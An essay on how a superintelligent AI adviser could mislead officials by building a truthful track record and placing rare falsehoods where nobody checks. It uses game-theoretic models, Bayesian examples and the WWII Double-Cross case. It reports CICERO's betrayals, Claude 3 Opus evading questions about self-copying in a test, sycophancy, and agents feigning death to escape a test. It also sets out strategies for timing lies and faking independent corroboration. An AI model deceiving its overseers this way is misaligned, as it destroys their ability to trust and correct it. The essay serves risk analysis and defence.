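# How a superintelligent AI could deceive people with mostly accurate information and a few well-placed falsehoods

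## What deception by a mostly truthful AI means

A superintelligent system is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including predicting and influencing people. No such system exists, but researchers who study the risks of building one ask whether it could deceive the people who rely on it. One concern is that it could tell the truth almost all the time. Its accurate answers would earn people's trust, and it would mislead them with a few false or slanted claims, placed where they matter most and are hardest to check.

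Suppose an AI adviser gives an official 20 factual claims each working day, or 5,000 a year. An honest adviser would make mistakes in 1% of them, or 50 claims, scattered over every subject the official deals with. A deceptive adviser makes the same 50 mistakes and adds 10 placed falsehoods. A placed falsehood is a false claim, put among many true ones, that affects a decision and that the receiver is unlikely to check. All 10 affect one decision, whether to renew a contractor's agreement to maintain a bridge.

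The deceptive adviser is wrong 1.2% of the time instead of 1%, and it tells one placed falsehood every 25 working days on average. Anyone who judges it by its yearly accuracy will see almost no difference. But the bridge decision may rest on a few dozen claims, and ten false ones could settle it.

In formal models of communication, the adviser is the sender, who chooses what to say, and the official is the receiver, who decides what to believe. The receiver's obvious defence is a spot check, in which someone checks a random sample of the adviser's claims against independent evidence. How well this works depends partly on the detection rate, the probability that checking a false claim shows it to be false.

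### Lies, half-truths and palters

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists four conditions for lying under the traditional definition. The speaker must make a statement, believe it is false, address it to another person, and intend that person to believe it. The adviser lies if it tells the official that the last inspection found no cracks when it has a report that lists several.

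Under this definition, leaving something out is not a lie, because it is not a statement. A true statement is not a lie either, even if it misleads. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Mary is paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. The adviser palters if the official asks whether the contractor has ever had a serious accident and it replies that the contractor passed a safety audit last month. Some philosophers do count such answers as lies, because the speaker has implied something she believes to be false.

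"Half-truth" is a looser term. It covers a statement that is partly true and partly false, such as "the contractor repaired all six joints on schedule" when the contractor repaired all six but finished two late. People also use it for a wholly true statement that gives only part of the picture, which is a palter if the sender uses it to mislead.

Deception is the broadest of these terms. It means deliberately or systematically causing someone to hold a false belief, whether by false statements or true ones. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, includes misleading truths, actions that convey a false impression, and withholding information. If the adviser's daily summaries never mention the complaints of the bridge's own engineers, and the official concludes that there are none, the adviser has deceived her without saying anything about them. Deception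 also has to succeed, so a lie that nobody believes does not count as deception.

Persuasion is any influence meant to change what a person believes or does, and much of it is harmless. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on large language models (AI systems that learn to predict patterns in text), describes changing other people's minds as one of the primary functions of language. An AI adviser persuades an official when it changes her mind by setting out the costs of two contractors and citing its sources. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the language model GPT-4 argued with people about conspiracy theories they believed. One participant doubted that burning jet fuel could melt the steel of the World Trade Center, and GPT-4 explained that steel loses about half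 its strength well below its melting point. Participants' belief in the theories fell by 16.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning instead of informing it. Suppose the adviser raises the bridge contract only late on Fridays, when the official is tired and signs whatever is in front of her. Everything the adviser says may be true, and the official may hold no false belief about the bridge, so manipulation can occur without deception. Manipulation is harder to distinguish from legitimate persuasion, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about where the boundary lies.

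### Four ways to mislead

Information manipulation theory, which the communication scholar Steven McCornack published in 1992, sorts misleading messages by which of the receiver's expectations they violate. McCornack took these expectations from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation assume the other party is cooperating. They expect enough information, and they expect it to be true, relevant and clear. A sender who secretly violates one of these expectations misleads the receiver, because the receiver still interprets the message as if the sender had met it.

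| What the sender alters | What the official assumes | How the adviser could mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| How much it tells | It has passed on everything that bears on the bridge | It reports three good inspections and omits the fourth |
| Whether it is true | Its claims are accurate | It reports a repair that never took place |
| Whether it is relevant | Its answer addresses her question | Asked about the contractor's bridges, it describes the contractor's roads |
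| How clearly it puts things | It uses plain words for plain facts | It describes cracks as "surface variation" |

Only the second row requires a false statement. A fact-checker who verified every sentence the adviser wrote could still miss the other three.

The theory grew out of a study in the late 1980s, in which McCornack put students in situations that had led other people to lie and asked what they would say, without telling them to lie or to be honest. He planned to sort their answers into true and false but could not, because the typical answer mixed the two. In a 2014 revision of the theory, McCornack and his colleagues argued that people rarely tell bald-faced lies. They slip small pieces of false information into otherwise truthful talk, and most often they leave out the troublesome part. A listener who does not already know the missing fact has almost no way to notice the omission.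 On this account, people ordinarily deceive by being mostly truthful, and the AI in this scenario would do the same with more skill, at a larger scale and with a long record of good advice.

In 1996 the communication scholar Scott Jacobs and his colleagues objected that the theory neglected the false conclusions listeners draw from what a speaker implies, and a year later McCornack himself conceded that it was not really a theory. People also differ in what they consider deceptive. Participants in early tests rated falsehood as more deceptive than the other three violations, while a study in Hong Kong found that people there considered falsehood and irrelevance deceptive, but not omission or vagueness. The four rows work best as a checklist of what a sender can alter.

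### Deception without intent

The traditional account of deception requires an intention to deceive, but nobody can currently settle whether an AI adviser has beliefs or intentions at all. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that a definition meant to protect people should not depend on the answer. A system that can persuade its operators to connect it to other computers is dangerous whether or not it has beliefs or intentions.

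Tarsney compares several definitions of AI deception. Ward and colleagues define deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. Park and colleagues leave out the deceiver's beliefs and say that an AI behaves deceptively when it systematically causes false beliefs in others as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. Kenton and colleagues adapt a definition from the study of animal signals. Under this definition, a sender deceives a receiver when the receiver responds to a signal in a way that benefits the sender and would make sense only if the signal meant something that is untrue.

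Tarsney's own definition depends only on the effect on the receiver. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. Under these conditions, which evaluators could approximate in practice, she has been given all the relevant information available to humanity and has had adequate time to think. Suppose the official puts the probability that the bridge needs major repairs at 40%, but would put it at 60% under those conditions, a gap of 20 points. A statement that lowers her estimate to 20% is deceptive. One that raises it to 70% is not, because it narrows the gap to 10 points. One that raises it to 90% is deceptive even though it moves her in the right direction, because it widens the gap to 30 points.

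This definition covers palters and omissions, and it requires no theory of machine minds. But it can miss placed falsehoods. If only the adviser has read the bridge's sensors, the public record may be incomplete or wrong, and the official's semi-ideal belief may therefore be wrong too. A false claim that agrees with a mistaken public record would not count as deceptive. The definition would also count some of the 50 honest mistakes as deceptive, since they too move her away from what she would believe with full information.

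The word "systematically" addresses that second difficulty. Honest mistakes should favour the contractor only some of the time. If an auditor finds ten errors that all favour the contractor, the auditor has grounds for concern without having to establish what the adviser intended.

Such a pattern can arise without a plan. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to tell users what they already think or want to hear. Developers commonly train language models on human ratings of their answers, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this may reward a model for manipulating the people who rate it. If the official likes the contractor, a sycophantic adviser might produce ten favourable errors simply because she rates favourable answers highly. The Conversation describes a starker case from a computer simulation of artificial life. Researchers set up a test to eliminate agents that replicated too fast, and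 the agents came to "play dead" during it. A goal of surviving drove this behaviour, and the agents didn't need a goal of deceiving anyone.

Intent still helps predict when a system will deceive, and Tarsney grants that a system that intends to deceive may do so in a wider range of circumstances. A sycophantic adviser makes errors that suit the official's preferences, whether or not anyone checks those claims. An adviser that aims to deceive would have reason to avoid falsifying claims that people check. The adviser that places ten falsehoods is of this second kind, which is much harder to catch than the sycophantic kind.

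### From Bostrom to current threat models

The best-known early version of this scenario is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes several "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading guide to the book, lists six of them: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI would use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and encourage courses of action that suit it. Tarsney notes that later writers gave more concrete examples, in which an AI might persuade people to connect it to the internet or copy its code to another machine, or dissuade them from shutting it down at a crucial moment.

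In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, brought the concern to a much wider audience. The Conversation quotes his warning on CNN that an AI much smarter than people would be "very good at manipulation" because it would have learned that from people. He added that less intelligent things have rarely managed to control more intelligent ones.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 LessWrong post, centres on an AI that is truthful most of the time, which neither Bostrom's superpower nor Hinton's warning requires. It describes a busy politician whose AI has given excellent advice for a long time, including a warning about an infrastructure bill that he ignored, with serious consequences. The AI then tells him that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining him. It uses the same helpful tone as always,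 and half a dozen other sources confirm the claim, but all of them trace back to the same AI. The post argues that a salesman is the wrong model for persuasion. The politician has good reason to believe the AI, and the main question is whether he notices anything wrong.

The scenario assumes that the AI outperforms humans at every job they can do remotely, and that it is trying hard to plant specific false beliefs, either because it seeks power or because a hostile party tampered with its training. It also assumes that different AI systems may collude and that nobody has put safeguards in place. Even under these assumptions, the author expects the AI to succeed only with claims that are somewhat outside normal opinion, and doubts that it could convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3.

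In the comments on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, one reader objected to the word "persuasive". The reader argued that the post describes a temptation to defer to a very competent adviser on every question of strategy, which hardly depends on skill at persuasion. The objection is fair, because an adviser with only ordinary skill at argument could rely on its record alone. Evidence about how well AI systems argue therefore covers only part of the scenario.

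### What researchers have observed so far

Current AI systems do mislead people, at least in games and tests. The Conversation describes CICERO, a system that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and conquest. Meta had described CICERO as largely honest. But while playing France, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised England protection there, and then told Germany that it was ready to attack. Diplomacy rewards betrayal, so the case is better evidence that CICERO could deceive than that it was inclined to. The same caution applies to a test that Bengio and colleagues reproduce, because researchers told the model, Claude 3 Opus, to defend its goal at all costs. They then let it find out that its operators planned to replace it. In its written reasoning, the model decided to be vague, and it then told the operators that it was not sure how a copy of itself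 had reached another server.

In experiments, AI systems can match human experts at writing persuasive text, and malicious groups have used them to try to sway political opinion. But Bengio and colleagues find little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or unusually effective in the real world. Only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. That figure covers public posts, so we can infer very little from it about a private adviser whose claims only one official reads.

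The adviser that plants ten falsehoods is still hypothetical. It would have superhuman ability, a long record of honest service and a consistent goal. The cases above show at most a consistent goal, and only for the length of a game or a test. It is hard to draw conclusions about such an adviser from present systems because researchers do not yet know whether AI systems are as good at instilling false beliefs as true ones. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so good conduct in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

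People who accept all of this still disagree about what would happen to the official. Some think the deception would work, because a superintelligent system could choose which claims to falsify and when, and years of good advice would give her reason to believe them. Others think people would resist it, because they don't easily give up their beliefs or make decisions with serious downsides on the word of a single source. Still others think independent checks would expose the falsehoods, because false claims about the world conflict with evidence that other people and AI systems can examine.

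## The case that a superintelligent system could mislead almost anyone

People who expect the deception to work argue that relying on the adviser is in the official's own interest, because her decisions turn out better when she does. A planted falsehood then looks like everything else the adviser tells her, and she has no more reason to doubt it than she had to doubt the surprising claims that proved true.

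### Why trusting the adviser pays

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a highly capable AI could use nearly all of the influences that shape what people believe. People trust sources that have helped them before, and the AI would have helped them more often than anyone else. They listen to colleagues, who would be consulting the same AI. They accept claims that suit their interests, and the AI could present almost any request as good for a politician's voters and his re-election. It could also choose which evidence to show them, or fake some. A person's determination to find out the truth is the hardest of these influences to exploit, but the author expects that most government officials won't make the effort.

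In the post's example, the politician's AI accuses his longtime adviser of undermining him. The evidence reaches him over a month. His chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work and has left much of his job to his own AI. In a think tank report that the politician's AI fabricated, compelling graphs make the adviser's foreign policy suggestions look consistently wrong. The politician also receives constituent emails demanding action on an issue the adviser told him to ignore, but only some of them come from real people. When he asks for the evidence against the accusation, the AI gives him the weakest counterarguments it can find.

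He also remembers that the last time he overruled the AI, his state spent $40 million on emergency repairs, his approval rating collapsed, and the AI spent hours helping him recover. He may recall times when the AI was wrong, and he may agonize over the decision. But the AI is his most capable adviser, and he needs capable advisers most when a decision is hard. The author thinks most cases would involve no such agonizing, because nothing about the claim would seem worrying.

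The author claims only that an AI could persuade most people to do something "slightly crazy", and doubts that it would need more than that to reach its goals. Its falsehoods could be about things that do sometimes happen, such as an adviser betraying a politician or a contractor repairing a bridge on time. The claim therefore covers almost all people but a much narrower range of falsehoods.

Competition adds to the pressure to trust the AI, because a politician who double-checks everything works more slowly than a rival who does not. The author expects the trusting rival to win. This holds only if the AI is so good that the time saved outweighs the occasional disaster, as the author assumes. Governments are already adopting AI. In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that xAI's model, Grok, would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network.

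One reader of the post pointed to a recent case in Britain, where police banned Israeli fans from a soccer match using evidence that included an earlier visit by the Israeli team that an AI system had made up. Nobody was trying to deceive the police, so the case shows only that a false claim can pass through an organisation and into an important decision. The falsehood was also discovered, and the reader reported that the local police chief had resigned over it.

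Another reader compared the AI to politicians' technical advisers. Such advisers often exaggerate the threats in their own field, and politicians often trust them too much or too little, yet democracies have survived. The author replied that human advisers rarely influence many decision makers at once, and that the politicians they advise still do most of the thinking about whether a claim is true. An AI that summarises documents and conversations would take over part of that thinking. This is a good reply if officials do hand over that much of their judgment. The reader also asked what catastrophic belief an AI could instil that a human adviser could not. The author had no specific guess but suggested that many smaller decisions could add up to a catastrophe.

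The AI researcher Beth Barnes described a similar mechanism in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which draws heavily on the researcher Carl Shulman's ideas. Barnes imagines an assistant that gives a user correct and relevant information about daily life, where the user already knows enough to judge the answers. The user then turns to it on questions she can't judge herself, expecting it to be more reliable than her friends, and lets it filter her news. The assistant's accuracy about daily life is good evidence of its knowledge, but much weaker evidence that it will be honest when the user doesn't know the truth.

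Barnes also set a harder test, which she called "highly competent persuasion". Researchers would warn people that an AI may lie and can generate realistic fake videos, then let them talk to it for as long as they liked. The AI would pass if half of them came away trusting it more than any other source, at least for a few days. That might be enough for lasting influence, because the AI would only have to make sure that people came back before the effect wore off.

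Barnes put the chance of this at 15%, and the chance of the trusted assistant at 30%. These are guesses about whether each would become technically possible, with around $100 million of effort, at least a year before AI systems could plan strategically over long periods. She called the numbers "very made-up", and we can learn little from them about a superintelligent system, which would have both abilities. She also rated persuasion as a much smaller threat, perhaps ten times smaller, than the standard scenarios in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend.

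In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue more generally that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligent system, even though nobody can say in advance how it would win. Similarly, an amateur can be sure that a strong chess program will beat him even if he can't predict its moves. People understand their own minds poorly, so an AI that understood human minds better might find ways to influence people that nobody has thought of. The chess comparison is less convincing for the bridge contract, because a chess program sees the whole board, while the adviser may not know that the official's brother-in-law is a structural engineer.

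### How much a good record proves

The official trusts the adviser because of its record, so it matters how much she should conclude from that record. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the adviser is honest, or odds of 1 to 1. She checks 50 of its claims and finds that all of them are true. For simplicity, assume that an honest adviser never makes a mistake.

If a dishonest adviser would lie one time in ten, at random, the probability that it would pass all 50 checks is 0.9 to the 50th power, or about 0.005. An honest adviser would certainly pass them all. Starting from even odds, the probability that the adviser is honest therefore rises to 1/(1 + 0.005), or about 99.5%.

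Now suppose a dishonest adviser would lie only on high-stakes matters that nobody checks. It would also be certain to pass all 50 checks. The official would see the same results from either adviser, so she should still think there is a 50% chance that hers is honest.

| What a dishonest adviser would do | Probability of honesty after 50 verified truths | After 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Lie at random, 1 claim in 10 | 99.5% | Almost 100% |
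| Lie at random, 1 claim in 100 | 62% | 99.3% |
| Lie at random, 1 claim in 500 | 52.5% | 73% |
| Lie only where nobody checks | 50% | 50% |

The rate of lying in the third row is the same as that of the adviser that places 10 falsehoods among 5,000 claims. Even if the adviser placed them at random, the official would learn almost nothing from 50 checks. She would eventually catch a random liar with enough checks, but no number of checks helps in the case shown in the last row.

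In practice, the official does not know what kind of liar the adviser might be. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that it is honest, a 25% chance that it lies one time in ten, and a 25% chance that it lies only where nobody checks. If she checks fifty statements and all are true, she can practically rule out the adviser that lies one time in ten. The probability that the adviser is honest rises to about two-thirds and stays there, however many more statements she checks, because an adviser that lies only where nobody checks would have produced the same record.

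An official who feels 99.5% sure that her adviser is honest after 50 good answers has made a natural mistake, because those answers rule out only a careless liar. The calculation assumes, however, that the adviser knows which claims she will check. If it has to guess, she may check some of its lies, which is the basis for recommending independent checks.

### Saving the lie for a large decision

A hostile adviser has good reason to behave like the one in the last row. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a receiver who must decide whether to trust a sender with unknown motives. The sender can show that it is reliable only through its actions, and it becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. The paper also describes when the sender benefits from exploiting that reputation.

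In a simplified version, the official makes a yes-or-no decision each day with a certain amount at stake. She gains that amount if the adviser tells her the truth and loses it if the adviser lies. A hostile adviser gets the opposite result, because its interests are directly opposed to hers. She finds out the same evening whether it lied, and if it did, she never listens to it again.

Suppose a hostile AI advises an official, and the stakes are 1 on each of the first nine days and 100 on the tenth. If the adviser lies on the first day, it gains 1 and permanently loses its influence. If it tells the truth for nine days and lies on the tenth, it loses 9 and gains 100, for a net gain of 91. In general, it should lie when today's stakes are more than half of what it expects to gain by keeping her trust. The good advice on the first nine days really does help the official, and she would lose that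 help if she dismissed the adviser. The adviser is willing to help her on those days so that it can mislead her on the tenth.

An official who understood all this would not treat the nine days as evidence of honesty, so she would begin the tenth day with her original estimate of the chance that the adviser is honest. If that estimate is 50%, the advice is no better than a coin toss and she should ignore it. If it is 90%, she should follow the advice, with a one in ten chance of being badly wrong. A hostile adviser therefore needs an official who trusted it from the start, or one who mistakes nine days of accurate statements about small matters for proof of honesty.

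Later researchers found the same pattern in other settings. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note that advisers in such models typically build trust early and then exploit it, which destroys the trust. In their own model, a spy whom everyone knows to be hostile may have a secret source of intelligence. The spy delays using the information in order to appear ignorant, and the target begins to act more openly. An AI could similarly gain from hiding how much it knows, for example if officials emailed each other about their plans to audit it, assuming it could not read the messages.

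Grant (2021), in *Trusting a Double Agent*, considered an agent who works with two rival intelligence organisations and found that the more one of them trusts the agent, the more inclined the agent is to side against it. This is because the agent can gain an advantage only at the expense of someone who trusts them.

An official can limit her early losses by starting with small decisions and moving on to larger ones. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, show that stakes rise in this way when the conflict of interest between sender and receiver may be large. But starting small gives the official little protection against an adviser that is waiting to mislead her on the large decisions.

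### Hiding lies among honest mistakes

In the ten-day example, a single lie ends the relationship because an honest adviser never gets anything wrong. Real advisers make mistakes, and *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to include them. The adviser in this version is an insider or market guru with private but imperfect information about an asset. When an announcement turns out to be false, investors cannot tell whether the guru lied or was mistaken, so a dishonest guru can manipulate prices repeatedly without investors ever fully finding out.

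In the bridge example, honest mistakes make deliberate falsehoods hard to detect. The honest adviser is wrong 50 times in 5,000 claims and the deceptive one 60 times, so an error is only 1.2 times as likely to come from the deceptive adviser as from the honest one. If the official is 50% confident that her adviser is honest and discovers one error, her confidence should drop to about 45%. About 90 accurate claims in a row would bring it back to 50%, and the adviser makes that many in less than a week.

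Suppose she somehow verified all 5,000 claims and found 60 errors. Her estimate would drop to about 28%, which might justify an investigation but would not prove anything. This calculation uses only the number of errors, not whom they favour, so honest mistakes hide the lies only from someone who looks just at the overall error rate.

As honest advisers improve, deliberate falsehoods also become harder to pass off as mistakes. If an honest superintelligent adviser made 5 mistakes a year instead of 50, an adviser that made 15 would stand out. A hostile system might respond by making harmless mistakes on purpose, but that would weaken the reputation it depends on.

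### When to spend a store of trust

In *The rational timing of surprise*, Axelrod (1979) studied the resources a government can use to surprise an opponent, such as double agents, broken codes and new weapons. Using such a resource risks revealing it, so the government has to decide whether to use it now or keep it for something more important. A hostile adviser faces the same choice with an official's trust, because using that trust to deceive the official risks losing it.

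*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) adapts the model to the question of when to exploit secret flaws in an enemy's computers, and compares this to deciding when a double agent should mislead the enemy. "Stealth" is the probability that the resource will still work next year if the owner uses it now, and "persistence" is the probability that it will still work if the owner leaves it alone. The owner knows what is at stake this year but not what will be at stake later, so the best policy is to use the resource only when the stakes reach a set threshold.

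Let q be the probability that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and G the average gain when they do. Let S be stealth, P persistence, and w a discount for having to wait a year. The value of the resource, V, is then:

V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

The first part covers the years in which the owner acts. The owner gains G and keeps the resource with probability S. The second part covers the years in which the owner waits and keeps it with probability P. Solving for V gives:

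V = qG / (1 − wP + qw(P − S))

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this by setting w at 0.9 and rolling a die each year, with the number rolled as that year's stakes. If persistence is 0.8 and stealth is 0.4, the resource is worth 5.47 to an owner who uses it every year. Waiting for a 6 reduces its value to 2.94, because the owner gives up every smaller gain and still has a 50% chance of losing the resource before a 6 comes up. The best policy is to use the resource on a roll of 3 or higher, which makes it worth 5.77.

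The incentive to wait grows when the largest events matter far more than ordinary ones, as they often do in politics. Axelrod and Iliev represent this with a die whose faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Suppose that an adviser who stays honest has a 99% chance of keeping the official's trust for another year, and that telling a falsehood cuts this to 10%. Under the formula, a hostile adviser should act on a 4 or higher with an ordinary die. With the uneven die, it should wait for the 32, which takes six years on average.

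But if the adviser can hide its lies among honest mistakes, as Benabou and Laroque's guru does, its stealth is much higher. At 90% stealth, the adviser's best policy with the uneven die is to act on 8, 16 or 32, one of which comes up every other year on average. An AI that hides its lies well therefore has less reason to wait. It is also likely to leave more lies for someone to find, so we should not assume that the most capable deceiver would lie only once.

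One of Axelrod and Iliev's cases is Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The worm damaged centrifuges by speeding some of them up in short bursts and stopped the control panel from showing the change. It avoided detection for 17 months and disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges. The plant's operators trusted instruments that had presumably been reliable before. But the worm relied on software flaws that others might soon have found and fixed, so its makers had a reason to use it quickly that an adviser whose reputation improves every year does not have.

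Axelrod's 1979 paper also warns that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large, and that better observation technology may increase the potential for deception. The official's situation suggests why, since the more closely she watches an adviser that behaves perfectly on small matters, the surer she becomes of how it will behave on a large one.

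### The Double-Cross System and D-Day

Britain used this strategy against Germany in the Second World War. MI5, the British security service, caught German spies and turned many of them into double agents, who sent their German handlers whatever MI5 wanted. The Twenty Committee, named after the Roman numeral XX, or "double cross", decided what information the agents could pass on. Much of it had to be true, because the Germans would soon have given up on agents who were always wrong. The committee's chairman, the Oxford historian John Masterman, wrote in *The Double-Cross System* (1972) that MI5 in effect ran Germany's spy network in Britain.

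Its most famous agent was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard whom the British called GARBO. He had volunteered to spy for Germany so that he could work against it. With his MI5 case officer, Tomás Harris, he invented a network of 27 sub-agents around Britain. In November 1942 GARBO mailed an accurate report about a convoy that had sailed for the Allied landings in North Africa. The letter was postmarked before the landings, but the British delayed it until the information was useless. In Sobel's model the sender has to give up valuable information to gain trust, but the delay let GARBO get credit for valuable information without helping the Germans.

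He did much the same on D-Day. In the early hours of 6 June 1944, GARBO tried to warn the Germans by radio that the invasion was coming, too late for them to do much about it. The German operator did not answer for hours, which made the warning even less useful and let GARBO complain about his handlers' negligence. Three days later he sent the message that all the earlier ones had prepared for, reporting that the Normandy landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. The army group supposedly assigned to that attack, under General George Patton, was largely fictitious. German commanders kept strong forces around Calais for weeks while the Allies established themselves in Normandy.

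We cannot say how much of this was GARBO's doing, because the Allies also used dummy equipment, fake radio traffic and other double agents, and many German commanders already expected an attack at Calais. But his case does show that a source can tell a large lie without ending the relationship. In July the Germans told him he had been awarded the Iron Cross. The absence of an attack at Calais did not prove he had lied, because his claim was about the Allies' plans, which could have changed. A hostile adviser could protect itself in the same way by placing its falsehoods in forecasts and claims about other people's intentions.

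The comparison has limits. British codebreakers were reading German intelligence messages, so MI5 could see which lies the Germans believed and adjust the next ones. An AI that manages the official's email would have a similar advantage, but one that only answers her questions would not. The official can also check what the AI tells her by telephoning the engineers who inspected the bridge. The Germans had almost no way to check what GARBO told them, because MI5 controlled their other agents in Britain and Allied aircraft kept most of their reconnaissance planes away.

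The deception also had to last only a few weeks, and MI5 had a whole staff keeping the stories consistent. *Le Bureau des Légendes*, a formal model of double agents who serve two rival agencies, suggests that a double agent can keep the trust of both sides for a while, but the risks of exposure accumulate and the arrangement inevitably collapses. An AI that deceived thousands of officials for years would have far more stories to keep consistent. But if it needed to influence only one decision, it could still do a great deal of harm before the deception collapsed.

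The comparison understates the danger in one respect. GARBO's handlers were wartime intelligence officers who knew that the enemy used double agents, whereas the official has no such training and no particular reason to think her adviser is hostile. But GARBO is famous because he succeeded. Double agents who aroused suspicion early left historians much less to write about, so the best-known case is a poor guide to the odds of success.

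### What the argument depends on

The argument assumes that the adviser has hostile aims, and the track-record calculation makes this assumption especially important. The official should follow the advice if she initially sees a 1% chance that the adviser is a careful liar, but not if she sees a 50% chance. She cannot determine which figure is right from the adviser's record, so she needs other evidence, such as how its developers trained it, whether anyone tampered with that training, and what tests of its internal workings have found.

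One of the post's readers expected developers to keep control of what their AI systems say on the biggest questions, such as whether AI systems are misaligned, but the author was not confident they would succeed. If someone notices a lie, the developer may be able to train the system to stop telling it. But the author doubted that general training in truth-seeking would work on a system already trying to deceive people, because it was unclear why that training would override the system's other aims.

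The AI also needs wide access to the people around its target, so that it can make one claim look like several independent reports. In the politician's case, the chief of staff, the think tank and the constituents all seem to confirm the accusation. Suppose he thinks at first that there is a 1 in 100 chance that his adviser is disloyal, and that each of six sources is four times as likely to report disloyalty if it is real. If the six are independent, he should multiply the odds by four six times and end up about 98% sure. If all six got the claim from the same AI, he should count it only once, which leaves him about 4% sure. The post therefore recommends against giving AI systems a large shared memory across a government, which would help copies of the same AI keep their stories consistent.

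Finally, no honest rival source can reach the target and be believed. The author considers what would happen if the wronged adviser defended himself to the politician in person. The politician might listen politely, treat this as one argument against many, and go on believing what he had reason to believe. The author compares this to tobacco executives, who maintained for years that smoking was safe. The comparison is weak because the executives had a large financial stake in their answer. The politician has no such stake in the accusation, and he loses a good adviser if he believes it and it is false.

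A competing AI might expose the lie, but the author points out that it would have to be in a position to notice the lie and want to expose it. The assumption that no one will expose the lie is the most demanding of the three, because it has to hold for everyone who knows something about the matter. In the bridge example, that includes the engineers who inspected the bridge, the rival firms that want the contract, and anyone who walks underneath and photographs the cracks. The other two assumptions concern the AI and how people have set it up, and an AI developer or a government could get both badly wrong.

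## The case that people are hard to mislead

Some psychologists and political scientists would expect the official to be much harder to fool than this. People have had to deal with dishonest advisers for as long as they have had language, and election campaigns change very few minds despite spending heavily to do so. If these researchers are right, the ten falsehoods about the bridge could fail before anyone audited them, because the official would either disbelieve them or not act on them.

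### How people decide whom to believe

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that humans have a set of mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from other people. Listeners hope to learn something true and useful, but speakers hope to affect their listeners, and a falsehood sometimes does that better than the truth. If listeners could not protect themselves, they might lose more than they gained by listening. People rely on each other's word all the time, so Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners judge trustworthiness well enough to benefit on average.

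People can be vigilant in this way and still trust each other a great deal. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking through a crowd. Pedestrians trust each other not to collide, but they also watch where everyone is going, mostly without noticing that they do, and pay more attention when someone looks careless or aggressive.

Part of this checking is judging whether the source is competent enough to know the truth and benevolent enough to share it. People can judge both separately for each topic. In one of the paper's examples, Joan is trustworthy about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. The official might trust the contractor's engineer about concrete but ignore his opinion on whether the contract should continue.

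People also check what they are told against what they already know. To understand a sentence, a listener has to recall some of what she knows about the subject, so she notices any conflict between the two with little extra effort. Suppose she believes Gil is a doctor, and her friend Lucy tells her he is 22. Since medical training takes many years, she must either doubt Lucy or give up the idea that Gil is a doctor. Similarly, if the adviser reports that the contractor repaired a joint in March, and the official remembers that snow kept everyone off the bridge that month, she must doubt either the adviser or her own memory.

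A speaker who expects to be doubted can offer an argument, and the listener can accept its conclusion because it follows from things she already believes. Vigilant people can therefore learn surprising things from sources they don't fully trust.

Some of these abilities appear early. Children notice when someone misuses a familiar word at 16 months. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before and who seem kind, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false.

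Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues seemed to show the opposite, that people believe everything first and correct it afterwards. Participants saw statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Those who were distracted when the signal came tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared.

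Sperber and colleagues wrote their paper to bring existing findings together and did not argue for each part of their account in detail. The experiments support the individual parts better than they support the claim that these parts evolved to form a defence against deception.

### Mercier's argument that people reject too much

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the paper, took the idea further. In *How Gullible Are We* (2017), he defined gullibility as accepting harmful messages out of undue deference, and found that the evidence from psychology does not support the old view that people are strongly gullible. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argued that almost all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by religious leaders, politicians or advertisers.

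Mercier argues in *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think* that when a claim doesn't fit what people believe, they keep their old belief unless they have a good argument for the claim or a strong reason to trust its source. They therefore reject true claims more often than they accept false ones. A manipulator who wanted a tired official to approve an unfamiliar proposal would be more likely to get a rejection.

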